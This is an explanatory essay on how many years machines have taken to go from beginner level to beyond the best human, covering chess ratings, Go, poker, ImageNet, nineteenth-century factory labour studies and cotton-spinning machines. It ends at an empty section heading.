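# How fast technologies have crossed the range of human performance, and what that says about AI

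## What crossing the human range means and why its speed matters

Chess programs took about half a century to go from the level of a human beginner to a level no person has ever reached. They entered the range of human play in 1957 and passed the top of it in 2006, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

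Other machines have crossed the human range at tasks such as spinning thread and adding figures. Those cases can provide a baseline for how long AI will stay at roughly human ability, meaning a first estimate made before looking at what is special about AI. A baseline is only as good as its reference class, the set of past cases that someone has judged similar enough to count. Comparing a chess program with a spinning machine also requires terms that fit both.

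### The human range and its milestones

The human range is the span of performance at one task from a beginner to the best person on record. For example, a new runner may need fifteen minutes to cover a mile of road, while the record is under four. That fits the estimate in AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* that the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Speed is measured on a ratio scale, meaning one with a true zero, so "four times as fast" has a definite meaning. Chess players are measured by Elo ratings, which are computed from game results and have no true zero. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins, but a player rated 2000 is not twice as good as one rated 1000.

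Now suppose an inventor sets out to build a carriage that travels the mile under its own power. We can date five milestones in its history. The first is the first attempt, when the carriage moves, perhaps for a few yards. It reaches beginner level when it finishes the mile in fifteen minutes, and the level of a typical practitioner when it keeps up with an ordinary club runner. The fourth milestone is beating the human record. The fifth comes when the carriage is clearly beyond the best human, so far ahead that a lucky day for the runner or a bad day for the engine could not change the result.

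The crossing time is the number of years between the machine reaching beginner level and surpassing the best human. If the inventor started in year 0, managed the quarter-hour mile in year 10 and broke the runners' record in year 30, the crossing took twenty years. If the carriage has passed the beginner but still loses to the record holder, the case is unfinished, and we know only that the crossing will take at least as long as the carriage has already spent inside the range.

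A person on a bicycle also beats every runner over a mile, but the bicycle goes nowhere by itself. This is assisted performance, which is what a person achieves with a machine rather than what the machine achieves alone. The blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that long after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, teams of a human and a computer could do better than either alone. The date of a machine's solo victory is therefore a poor guide to when its human partner stopped adding anything.

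The range starts at a beginner rather than the worst person alive because, as AI Impacts points out, for most tasks some people cannot do the task at all. If the range began with them, every machine would enter it on the day it first did anything, and the dates would be uninformative. Each task also has its own range, so a single date for "human level" would hide the differences between tasks. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, observed in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) that a machine's skills can develop at different rates, so by the time an AI had the full set of human skills, it would be far better than people at many of them. Computers, for example, passed people at arithmetic long ago.

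### Three clocks

People who argue about how fast machines overtake humans often have different stretches of time in mind. One stretch runs from the first attempt to beginner level, and it can last many years or none. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program for the board game Go to 1968 and finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987, so reaching that level took at most nineteen years. The earliest complete chess program seems to have already played like a beginner. Alexander guesses that this is because the worst human players may be nearly as bad at chess as possible.

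The crossing time comes next. For Go it was more than thirty years, from some point before 1987 until 2017.

The adoption lag is the number of years between a machine outperforming the best human and doing most of the work. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives one reason for this lag, which is that most users of a new product already own something slightly worse, so they switch gradually. The machines keep improving in the meantime. The group's table for Go has a row for the years after 2017, but it records how strong the programs became, not how many people relied on them. Adoption can also come before the crossing ends. For example, a carriage slower than the best runner may still carry all the mail if it is cheap and never tires.

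Estimates of how long Go programs took to rise through the human range run from six months to more than thirty years, depending on where the count starts. In 1997 the best program beat an eleven-year-old, given a head start of eleven stones. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game, and in March 2016 one beat Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion, by four games to one. Slate Star Codex quotes an older text in which Alexander had described this history both as a twenty-year rise from losing to children to beating everyone, and as a six-month rise from no professional victories to the top. Both counts are correct, but the six months cover only the range between a professional and a champion. The twenty years start with a program that was already past beginner level by Grace's dating, so only her figure of more than thirty years measures the whole crossing.

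### What depends on the crossing time

The time AI takes to cross the human range determines how long a society works with machines of roughly human ability before it has better ones. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues against a scenario in which this period never happens. In that scenario, AI never spends years "employable but cognitively limited", and it is superhuman before anyone notices that it is nearly human. Alexander describes an extreme version, in which an AI matches an average person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein on January 2.

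Whether a crossing takes one day or fifty years matters a great deal to the people whose work is at stake. If it takes forty years, a woman who enters the trade at twenty, when machines perform at a beginner's level, can retire at sixty as they pass the best of her colleagues. If it takes four years, a student who enrols when machines are at that level graduates into a trade where they outperform everyone. Most practitioners get less notice than the crossing time suggests, because the machine passes the typical practitioner well before it passes the best.

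The speed of a crossing also affects how long people can check the machine's work. While a machine is inside the human range, some people can still do the task better than it can and recognise its mistakes. A long crossing gives engineers and regulators years of such mistakes to learn from. The forum post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* says that the breadth of the human range affects whether developers can align AI (make it do what they intend) iteratively, correcting the faults of one generation of systems before the next arrives. It also claims that this breadth determines how long people have between AI that matters to the economy and AI that could threaten their existence. Dated cases can't establish this second claim, because it treats general ability as one task with one range, whereas the cases concern single skills.

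Grace gave a practical reason for wanting the answer in a 2021 interview on episode 10 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. She said that if AI is going to improve itself very fast, people may need to prepare in advance for anything they want to happen afterwards, while slower change would call for a different approach. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, one question her group took on was how much notice to expect of disruptive change.

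A long crossing serves as a warning only if somebody notices that it has begun, and the records of early performance are poor. The first Go programs seldom played in human tournaments, so they had no ratings, and Grace had to rely on informed guesses about their strength, some of them from someone who had written a successful Go program. Asher Ellis had the same problem with poker in an independent project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. Developers had tested their programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, so no results showed when a program first played like a novice. In the variant called limit hold 'em, Ellis found that programs took eighteen years to go from "better than average" in 1997 to unbeatable in 2015. The full crossing took longer, since that count begins partway up the range.

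### Where the question came from

The dispute goes back to a claim about minds in general. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, drew a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein on it, and put the last two almost on top of each other. He argued that the distance between them is tiny in the space of possible brain designs. The essay didn't say how many years AI would take to cross that distance, but AI Impacts notes that people sometimes make forecasts from arguments like this. They reason that if the human range is narrow, AI should need little development effort to cross it, and the progress will seem very fast to onlookers.

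AI Impacts, which Grace and the researcher Paul Christiano started in 2014, used past cases to answer this. *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (Grace, January 2015) announced a new page on the human range and opened with chess, where programs beat better and better players for about four decades before one passed Kasparov. The page covered five cases: chess, Go, checkers, the handling of physical objects and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The page's conclusion was that crossing the human range takes on the order of decades.

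The evidence for that conclusion was uneven. Robots were still clumsy at handling objects, so that crossing was incomplete. For *Jeopardy!*, the group had seen only the top of the range, where a program went from the lower end of champion level to beating the best player in two or three years. It assumed that the distance from beginner to champion was at least four times as long, which gave a minimum of a decade. The group also warned that the cases it knew most about were board games and that slow crossings might be less common elsewhere.

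In October 2020 the group published case studies with dates and sources. AI Impacts (2020) summarises how long programs took to cross the human range in each: around fifty years for chess, over thirty for Go, over thirty for English draughts (also called checkers), about twenty for the video game StarCraft, and three for ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into categories. The StarCraft crossing may be incomplete, since the summary has programs reaching "high professional level", while the table by Korzekwa (2020) labels the same end point superhuman. The ImageNet figure covers the time from matching an untrained person's accuracy to matching a trained person's. ImageNet is the only task in the set that is not a game, and it was crossed by far the fastest, which is a reason for caution in assuming that other work will take decades as board games did.

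Grace told Filan that it often takes decades to get through the human range, but added that she had not looked at all the cases systematically. The project did not grow much afterwards. Its index, AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, lists only AI cases and adds one more, the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. It is still labelled a stub and was last changed in October 2022.

AI Impacts did study older technologies, including cotton gins, but it was looking for discontinuities, which are single advances worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019) describes the investigation, which ran from at least 2015 to 2019 and found that jumps of more than about ten years were rare. That result does not show how long a crossing takes. Steady progress can carry a machine through the human range in a few years if it is fast enough, and a ten-year jump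 in the middle of a fifty-year crossing still leaves forty years to go. AI Impacts wanted to know, for instance, whether fairly good cotton gins existed just before Eli Whitney built his. Measuring a crossing time requires knowing when a gin first cleaned cotton as fast as a novice working by hand, and when one first outdid the quickest worker. For machines like that, the evidence has to come from economic history, using trials, output figures and wage books kept for other purposes.

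## How to measure a crossing: the scale, the human range and the dates

To find out when a cotton gin first outdid the fastest hand worker, a historian has to start by choosing a scale, such as pounds of cotton cleaned in an hour or pounds clean enough to sell. A gin that beats the worker on the first scale may fall short on the second. The historian then fixes the bottom and top of the human range on that scale, and looks for dates last. Working in this order makes the historian less likely to define "better than the best human" after the fact to fit a famous event.

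### Choosing the scale

Arpad Elo, the physicist who designed the chess rating system, sorts measuring scales into four types in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). A nominal scale only distinguishes things, like the numbers on football shirts. An ordinal scale puts them in order. An interval scale also gives the distance between them, as the Celsius scale does for temperatures. A ratio scale also has a true zero.

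Hourly output and error rates are on ratio scales, like speed, because zero means no output or no errors. A percentile, the share of people a performer beats, is only ordinal. Elo ratings, which the best-documented crossing depends on, are on an interval scale.

Elo assumed that a player's performances scatter around an average level in a bell curve. He set the standard deviation of that curve, a measure of scatter, at 200 points, which puts about two-thirds of a player's performances within 200 points of the average. When two people play, both of them scatter, so the gap between their performances has a standard deviation of about 283 points (200 times the square root of two). If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, then

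expected score = Φ(D / 283)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. In Elo's table, a lead of 50 points gives an expected score of 57 percent, and a lead of 285 points gives 84 percent. After each event the organisers adjust the rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (points scored − points expected)

K is a number between 10 and 32 that controls how far a few games can move a rating. If a player is expected to score five points out of ten but scores seven, their rating rises by 20 when K is 10 and by 64 when K is 32.

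The ratings themselves are arbitrary. Elo set 2000 as the upper level for a strong club player because chess players were used to that number, and adding 500 to everyone's rating would change no prediction. Differences between ratings are meaningful only among players connected by games, directly or through shared opponents. If two groups never play each other, each group's ratings could be accurate within that group but wouldn't show which group was stronger. This becomes a practical problem when one of the groups is made up of computers.

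The choice of scale can make the same people look close together or far apart. AI Impacts gives chess ratings of 1500 for an average player, 2200 for professional level and 2882 for the highest human rating, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. By rating, the professional is almost exactly halfway between the other two, 700 points above the average player and 682 below Carlsen. But Arpad Elo thought that players above 2200 might make up only the top one percent of a national pool. On that estimate, the average player would be near the 50th percentile, the professional near the 99th and Carlsen at the very top, less than one point above the professional.

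A program that gains 50 Elo points a year would need fourteen years to get from average to professional level, and about as long again to reach Carlsen's. It would pass half of all players in the first fourteen years and only the last one percent in the next fourteen, so someone tracking its percentile might well conclude that progress had stalled.

Error rates can mislead in a similar way. If one person sorts 980 out of 1,000 photographs correctly and another sorts 998, their accuracy differs by less than two percentage points, but the first makes ten times as many mistakes. People looking at the same results may therefore disagree about whether the two are nearly equal or far apart.

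The choice of units doesn't change the date of a finished crossing. A program that overtakes Carlsen in rating also overtakes him in percentile, because both scales put the players in the same order. Redefining the task can change the date, as when a gin that cleans more cotton but cleans it badly is judged on quality as well as quantity. Units matter most for unfinished crossings, where somebody has to judge how much of the range is left, and for claims that the human range is narrow.

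### Fixing the two ends of the human range

Even in running, the width of the human range depends on the distance. AI Impacts estimates that the fastest people are about four times as fast as mediocre runners over the mile, but only about twice as fast over 100 metres. A carriage that doubled its speed every ten years would therefore take about twenty years to go from mediocre to record speed over the mile, and about ten over 100 metres.

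David Wechsler, a psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, published the widest early survey of such ratios in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). Stephenson (1936) describes the method in a review of the book. Wechsler collected about ninety sets of measurements, each covering from about 200 to nearly 100,000 people. In each set he compared the 2nd and the 999th person in every thousand, leaving out the most extreme person at either end because a single freak case or recording error could distort the result. The ratio was 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.44 for body weight, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a hard learning test. Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they suppose.

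His figure of 1.04 for body temperature shows how much a ratio depends on where the scale's zero is. Temperatures of 36 and 37.5 degrees Celsius have that ratio, but their ratio is about 1.005 when measured from absolute zero. His figure of 2.30 for intelligence quotients is open to the same doubt, because a score of zero would not mean that a person had no intelligence.

Stephenson raised a related objection from his own experience with tests. Each year about 400 students took an intelligence test for entrance to University College London, and their scores ranged from about 50 to about 400, a ratio of eight. The test had a time limit, so slow candidates seldom finished a question while quick ones finished hundreds. He argued that the ratio would keep growing with more questions and more time, and could reach the hundreds with a wide enough range of candidates. He accepted Wechsler's small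 ratios for bodily capacities but expected much larger ones for mental work. The measured range of mental ability may therefore depend as much on the test's design as on the people who take it.

Output at work is harder to stretch like this because somebody pays for it. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, compared jobs by how much information a worker has to process. The standard deviation of output was about 19 percent of the average in simple jobs, 32 percent in medium-complexity jobs and 48 percent in complex ones. Output varied considerably more in sales jobs, which they treated separately. They corrected the data for measurement error, which exaggerates the differences between workers, and for selection, which hides some of the differences because the people in a job vary less than the people who might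 do it.

By those percentages, a worker one standard deviation above the average in a simple job produces about 1.5 times as much as a worker one standard deviation below it (1.19 divided by 0.81). In a complex job, the ratio is more than 2.8. A machine whose output grew by a fixed percentage each year would take nearly three times as long to cover that range in the complex job as in the simple one. This is a reason to expect slower crossings in complex work, if machines improve equally fast at both, which they may not.

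The ratio becomes less useful further from the average. In a complex job, a worker two standard deviations below the average produces 4 percent of the average output and one two standard deviations above produces 196 percent, so the ratio between them rises to 49. Most of that rise comes from the bottom of the range, where a tiny change in output has a large effect on the ratio. When the lowest score is zero, the ratio can't be computed at all. AI Impacts mentions a year in which a third of the entrants to the Putnam, a mathematics competition for students, scored zero and someone scored 100.

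The bottom of the human range therefore needs a definition that someone could check, such as "a person who has had ten lessons". Data from inside a profession won't show where that level is. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. But everyone in that laboratory was good enough to work there, so even the weakest was well above a beginner.

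The top of the human range depends on how many people compete. Suppose chess players' ratings form a bell curve around 1500 with a standard deviation of 300 points. The best of 1,000 players will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, at roughly 2470. The best of a million will be about 4.9 standard deviations above, at roughly 2960. The top is almost 500 points higher in the larger group, even though average skill is the same, and a program gaining 50 points a year would need about ten more years to reach it.

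Real competitors also train, and more of them train seriously when there is something to win. Elo compared seven European socialist countries, where the state supported chess, with nine other strong chess countries in Europe. The socialist countries had about a third more players per inhabitant (1.91 per thousand against 1.41) but more than twice as many titled players (1.84 per million against 0.80). Elo attributed the difference mainly to government support. He also thought the influence ran both ways, since successful masters attract new players.

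Records for older trades can understate the best human performance. If a few thousand people in one district spun thread for a living and nobody timed them, the fastest speed on record is probably well below what the fastest spinner could do. Measured against that record, a machine will appear to pass the best human too early. Wechsler's ratios have the same limitation, since his top performer was only the second-best person in a thousand.

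The best human record can also rise while the machine is still approaching it. Elo gave Bobby Fischer a rating of 2780 in 1972 and called it the highest of any player, living or dead. Garry Kasparov later reached 2851, and Carlsen 2882. AI Impacts suspects that Carlsen's rating is partly due to computers, because top players now study how the machines play. The safest approach is to date the crossing against the record at the time, then check whether later human records would change the date.

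### Dating the milestones in chess

With a scale and both ends of the human range, we can date the crossing in chess. AI Impacts takes a rating of 800 as beginner level and dates the first program at that level to 1957. That program was probably Alex Bernstein's, which some histories call the first complete chess program. The top of the range was Kasparov's 2851. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902 on a list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tests programs by playing them against one another. The crossing therefore took 49 years.

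The dates of the other milestones are less exact. The first attempt could be the program that Alan Turing published in 1951, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) describes as the first able to play a full game. Turing wrote it on paper and worked out the moves himself. Machines passed the average player, rated 1500, no later than 1984, when the Swedish list began and its top entry was rated 1631. So they were better than the average player for at least 22 years before they surpassed the best.

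In 2006 Rybka was rated 51 points above Kasparov's best, which by Elo's table means an expected score of 57 percent. Against Carlsen at his later peak, its expected score would have been 53 percent, so it was not yet clearly beyond the best human. A program reached that point in 2008, when the leader of the Swedish list was rated 3238. Part of this jump came from faster computers, which the association introduced at the same time as a new version of Rybka, and the average program on the list gained about 120 points. Even with all 120 points subtracted, the leader's expected score against Carlsen at his peak would have been about 80 percent.

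AI Impacts has given both 1997 and 2006 as the end of the crossing in chess. *Historic trends in chess AI*, from February 2020, dates superhuman chess programs to 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The October page on crossing times uses 2006, because winning a match doesn't show that Deep Blue would have had the higher rating.

The arithmetic supports the later page. Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½, or 58 percent of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points. But the match was level before the sixth and last game, and if Kasparov had won that game, the same calculation would have put Deep Blue about 60 points behind him. Reversing the result of one game therefore changes the estimate by about 120 points, more than twice the margin by which Rybka later passed Kasparov's record.

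Results against other strong players also suggest that 1997 was early. In *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (2003), the statistician Jeff Sonas calculated that top computers had performed against humans at a rating of 2444 in 1995–1997 and 2647 in 1998–2000, then only 62 points higher in 2001–2003. He judged the best grandmasters and the best computers to be closely matched even then. Deep Blue was a machine that IBM had built, while the Swedish list tests programs on standard hardware. The two end dates therefore mark partly different events, since one is when some machine first beat the champion and the other is when a program on an ordinary computer had the higher rating.

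The 2006 date has a weakness too, because Rybka earned its 2902 rating against other programs, while Kasparov earned his 2851 against people. The Swedish association used games between programs and human players to connect the two pools, and repeatedly found that its ratings were too high. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* lists seven corrections between 1985 and 2000, all downward, totaling about 280 points.

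The last correction was the largest. In an August 2000 statement reprinted by Sonas, the association's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, explained that the level of the list still depended on 337 tournament games against Swedish players, none later than 1991. Newer results showed that the best programs did worse against people than the list implied, so the association took 100 points off every rating. Sonas believed that the ratings had drifted upward again since then. He argued that programs improve fastest against other programs, because searching a move or two deeper helps a lot against an opponent that searches the same way, but much less against a person who never looked that far ahead. The newer games were also weak evidence about play at the top, since more than 80 percent of the human players in them had ratings below 2550.

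The crossing date depends on how the Swedish list is adjusted. Without the correction made in 2000, the top program on the list would have passed Kasparov's 2851 in 2002. If the list had drifted up by another 100 points by 2006, Rybka's true level was about 2800 and the crossing came in 2008. The start date can change too, because a chart that the computer scientist L. Stephen Coles published in 2002 puts a machine at over 1000 around 1950. The table gives the crossing time in years for each combination of start and end dates.

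| Start | Deep Blue's match, 1997 | List without the 2000 correction, 2002 | List as published, 2006 | List with another 100 points off, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1950 | 47 | 52 | 56 | 58 |
| 1957 | 40 | 45 | 49 | 51 |

The answers run from 40 to 58 years. That's a wide spread for the best-documented case, and it means "49 years" sounds more precise than it is. But every combination gives at least four decades, so the result is reliable enough to show that the crossing took decades rather than years.

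The start date is the least reliable. AI Impacts could not find transparent sources for any of the low early ratings. The rating of 800 for 1957 comes from a chart in *Robot*, a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't seem to say where he got it. Coles's chart has no sources either. AI Impacts chose Moravec's figure because he seemed more reliable and because the later start makes the human range look narrower, which works against the group's own finding that crossings are slow. Coles's date is also doubtful because it would mean a machine was playing above beginner level at about the time Turing was writing a program that could finish a game.

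The 800 must be a later estimate, because there were no Elo ratings in 1957. Elo only began work on his system in 1959, and American players started using it in 1960. If machines reached 800 in 1967, the crossing took 39 years by the Swedish list or 30 by Deep Blue's match. The length also depends on which rating represents a beginner, since Elo's own table calls everyone below 1200 a novice. An older AI Impacts page starts higher still, at 1300, and estimates from Coles's chart that the crossing took roughly forty years. Coles seems to have written the article before 1993, though, so the last part of the chart's line is a forecast.

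### Errors to check for

Four mistakes can shift a crossing time by years, and they are easy to make with any machine.

- Taking one match for a rating. Elo wanted at least thirty games before he had reasonable confidence in a rating. His formula gives no answer at all for a player who wins every game or loses every game, which is a nuisance for dating machines, because very weak and very strong programs tend to do exactly that.

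- Overlooking unequal conditions. Sonas found that computers did better against a human opponent as a match went on, but found no such trend in tournaments with several people and computers. He thought the likeliest cause was that the person got tired. A long match can therefore make a machine look stronger than it would over a few games. Time limits and hardware can tilt a contest too, and people have argued over the conditions of the StarCraft matches for similar reasons.

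- Taking an untrained person for a beginner. In the 1930s Elo taught chess to schoolchildren on playgrounds in Milwaukee, and marked differences in skill appeared after only two weeks. A person who has never tried a task may be far below someone with a fortnight's practice, so a count that starts from the untrained person can come out too long. With ImageNet the choice of human comparison gives two different datings.

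- Counting copies as confirmation. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) looks like a second source for the rise of chess programs. Its compilers read the ratings for 1985 to 2019 off a Chess.com video, which had used the Swedish list, and took the later ones from the list directly. Any error in the Swedish ratings is in both, and neither series covers the 27 years between Bernstein's program and 1984.

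## Machines that replaced hand work and muscle

A chess program plays without help, but an eighteenth-century spinning machine needed someone to turn its wheel and mend broken threads. Nearly all the evidence about manufacturing therefore concerns assisted performance, comparing a person at a machine with a person using hand tools. We can use it to estimate when a worker at a machine first produced more than the best hand worker, but not when the machine could go through its motions unaided. In cotton spinning, the second milestone followed the first by about half a century.

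The largest set of such comparisons is *Hand and Machine Labor*, which the US Commissioner of Labor published in 1899. It covers hundreds of products, but at only two dates each. The data on cotton spinning cover more dates, so they give some idea of what happened in between.

### The Hand and Machine Labor study

In 1886 Carroll Wright, the first Commissioner of Labor, gave Congress examples of the labour that machinery saved. In a ten-hour day, one worker with hand tools turned and fitted one musket stock, while three workers who divided the job and used special machines finished between 125 and 150. Congress asked for a fuller investigation in 1894, partly because the men who knew both the old methods and the new were "fast passing away". *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) describes how Wright's department conducted the investigation.

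The work took five years. The agents covered 672 products, 626 of them manufactured goods. For each product, they looked for a workshop that made it by hand and a factory that made it with machines. They listed every operation in order and recorded how long it took, who did it, with which tools, and whether steam or water supplied the power. They usually collected two accounts of each method and published the more complete one.

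The agents defined each product narrowly and adjusted the quantities to make the hand and machine versions comparable. For instance, one factory made 300 fourteen-tooth garden rakes using six men and sixteen operations, so the agents divided its times by 25 to get the labour for a dozen rakes. They also matched hand operations to machine operations, which was often complicated. Making a pair of men's laced shoes took 72 operations by hand and 173 in the factory. Some of the factory's operations were parts of a job the shoemaker did in one step, and others were new, such as firing the steam engine.

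The tables were too complicated for the statisticians of the day, and Wright conceded that he couldn't add them up. Atack and his co-authors digitised them more than a century later. For each matched operation, they divided the machine time by the hand time, counting the labour of everyone involved. They averaged the logarithms of the ratios and converted the result back into a ratio. If one operation falls to half the hand time and another to a fiftieth, this method gives one tenth. An ordinary average would give 26 percent, nearly all of it from the operation that fell to half.

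Atack, Margo and Rhode found in their working paper *Mechanization Takes Command* (2020) that, by this measure, machine production cut the time for an operation by about 85 percent. In the published article of the same name (2022), they left out every product whose hand version used any steam or water power, and the reduction was 83 percent. The saving was slightly larger for whole products, with total labour time falling by a factor of seven even when the factory's new operations were included.

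### How much of the gain came from power

Only about 55 percent of the matched operations in the factories used steam or water power. To find out how much the power contributed, Atack and his co-authors compared powered and unpowered operations within the same product. Power cut the time by a further 65 percent, on top of whatever saving the unpowered operations also showed. Its share of the average gain was therefore

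(1.037 × 0.552) / 1.761 = 0.325

where 1.037 is the extra saving from power, 0.552 is the share of operations that used it and 1.761 is the average saving, with both savings expressed as logarithms. This makes power responsible for about a third of the gain.

That may be too high, because managers probably installed machines where they expected to save the most time. The authors tried to correct for this by asking a colleague who knew the history of technology which kinds of work could have been mechanised by the end of the century. The colleague saw only a list of words for the operations, such as "cutting", "stitching" and "finishing". When the authors estimated the effect of power from those answers instead of the managers' choices, power's share fell to about a quarter.

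In the 2020 working paper, a similar correction had instead raised the estimate, from 20–28 percent to 30–33 percent. The exact share evidently depends on the method of analysis, but in both versions something other than power accounts for most of the gain.

The factories divided the work more finely, which explains part of the gain. The median number of operations per worker was two in hand production and one in machine production. Atack and colleagues estimate that the division of labour accounted for about 16 percent of the gain, half as much as power did, though they don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Large production runs and shorter working days accounted for another few percent.

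Their regression also implies that an average operation done without power took about 30 percent as long as it had in the hand workshop, and about 11 percent as long with power. So people who did one job all day, mostly with simple tools, had become about three times as fast without an engine.

The agents recorded ordinary workshops, not the fastest workers, but a sixfold gain would still put the average factory worker well beyond any plausible hand worker. Wechsler's ratio between fast and slow card sorters was only 2.5. Power alone made an operation two to three times as fast, depending on which of the 2022 estimates we use, so it gave a much smaller lead over a quick hand worker in an equally well-organised shop.

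### Two snapshots without a path

According to Atack and colleagues, the agents also compared the quality of the goods, judging the factory version better for 60 percent of the products, the hand version better for 6 percent, and seeing no difference in the rest. Because the agents had looked for factories whose goods were not inferior, the comparison shows that good machine-made versions existed by the 1890s, but not how common they were or how long manufacturers had taken to reach that quality.

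The products were not a random sample either, and the agents chose the most modern factories they could find. They could find hand workshops from the 1890s for only a quarter of the products. For the rest they relied on older records, one from 1813, and on average the hand figures were 27 years older than the machine figures. This age gap made the machines look somewhat better. Atack and colleagues (2022) found that each extra year between the two records was associated with a machine time about 0.6 percent lower, which adds up to about 15 percent over 27 years and is small compared with a sixfold difference.

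A more serious limitation for our purpose is that the study has no measurements between the old method and the new one. According to the study, a gap of the size it found would require output per worker to grow by about 1.8 percent a year throughout the nineteenth century. At that rate output doubles in 39 years, so if the best hand worker was twice as fast as a typical one, factory workers would have taken about four decades to get from the typical level to the best. But a single invention that made workers six times as fast overnight would have produced the same two figures, with no time spent in the human range. To tell gradual improvement from a sudden jump, we need a technology that people measured several times along the way.

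### Cotton spinning and the human range

A woman spinning cotton on a hand wheel drew out the loose fibres with one hand and turned the wheel with the other to twist them, then stopped to wind the new length of yarn onto the spindle. She could make only one thread at a time. The historian Edward Baines called this "an extremely slow mode of spinning" in an 1835 text reprinted in *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning* (2017). Thousands of cottage spinners working from morning till night couldn't supply the weavers.

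Spinners measured yarn in hanks of 840 yards. They measured its fineness by the count, the number of hanks in a pound. A pound of coarse yarn with a count of 16, written 16s, is 13,440 yards long, and a pound of 80s is five times as long.

Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022), in *After the great inventions*, estimate that a full-time hand spinner made about eight hanks of 16s yarn a day, or half a pound. A description from 1780 implies six hanks, although those spinners also had to prepare the cotton and reel the yarn. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates about a pound of coarse yarn a day, which would be sixteen hanks of 16s. Humphries and Schneider, in *Wages at the Wheel*, quote him as attributing that output to "a sturdy hardworking young spinner". Their *Response to Allen* objects that the evidence shows spinners making a pound a day only in unusual circumstances.

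Their objection matters for estimating what a typical spinner earned, but it matters less here, because an output that spinners reached only in unusual circumstances is a reasonable stand-in for the best human performance. We can assume that a typical spinner produced six to eight hanks of 16s a day and the best about sixteen. The fastest spinner may have done better, since nobody held timed contests.

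### When the spinning machines passed the hand wheel

James Hargreaves's spinning jenny let one person spin several threads at once. Hargreaves invented it in 1764, and the 1770 patent drawings show sixteen spindles, according to the University of Warwick's *Cotton and the industrial revolution*. Maw and colleagues estimate that a jenny of this size produced about 26 hanks of 16s a day. That is more than three times what a typical hand spinner made and 60 percent more than Allen's figure for a sturdy young spinner.

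The smallest of the early jennies had eight spindles. If each spun as fast as a spindle on the larger jenny, one person could make about thirteen hanks a day, more than a typical hand spinner but less than the best. By these figures, the jenny was within the human range in 1764 and above it by 1770.

The start date is uncertain, as it was for chess. The six-year figure runs from the first jenny to one that outproduced every hand spinner, and it leaves out any earlier machine that worked badly. In 1738, Lewis Paul introduced a machine that drew out cotton with rollers. If a worker using it already produced as much as a beginner at a spinning wheel, the crossing began then and lasted up to 32 years. No early jenny survives, so nobody can test how much the first one produced.

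Two other machines followed within fifteen years of the jenny. Richard Arkwright's water-frame, from the late 1760s, used rollers and spun continuously. Samuel Crompton's mule, from about 1779, combined features of the jenny and the water-frame. The throstle was a later, lighter version of the water-frame. The table gives Maw and colleagues' estimates for all of them. The last column converts their figures into hours of spinning labour per 100 pounds, assuming a twelve-hour day throughout.

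| Machine | Count of yarn | Hanks per worker per day | Hanks per spindle per day | Hours per 100 lb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand wheel, 1760s | 16s | 8 | 8 | 2,400 |
| Jenny, 1770s | 16s | 26 | 1.6 | 750 |
| Water-frame, 1770s | 24s | 51 | 1.6 | 560 |
| Mule, 1770s | 40s | 40 | 1.25 | 1,200 |
| Jenny, 1790s | 16s | 74 | 1.2 | 260 |
| Water-frame, 1790s | 24s | 92 | 2 | 310 |
| Mule, 1790s | 40s | 141 | 1.25 | 340 |
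| Throstle, early 1830s | 24s | 761 | 4.5 | 38 |
| Power-assisted mule, early 1830s | 40s | 828 | 3 | 58 |

Output per worker in spinning rose about a hundredfold between the 1760s and the early 1830s, doubling roughly every ten years. The first machines multiplied a worker's output by three to six, and later improvements multiplied it by another fifteen to twenty. Baines wrote in 1835 that a spinner made as much in a day as the old methods produced in a year. Maw and colleagues estimate nearly the same ratio, with a hand spinner making about 2,000 hanks in a year of 250 working days and a mule spinner with a few child helpers making 1,788 in a day.

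Hours per 100 pounds can mislead as a measure of spinning speed, because a pound of fine yarn is much longer than a pound of coarse yarn. In the 1770s, a worker took longer to spin 100 pounds of yarn on a mule than on a jenny, but the mule yarn was two and a half times as long.

These figures also leave out the people who prepared the cotton. When Maw and colleagues include them, the early jenny only doubles output per worker, from about 94 pounds of yarn a year to 187. By 1850, output per worker was over 2,900 pounds. With preparation included, the first jennies still outproduced a typical hand team, but their lead over a very good one must have been slim.

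### Many slow spindles

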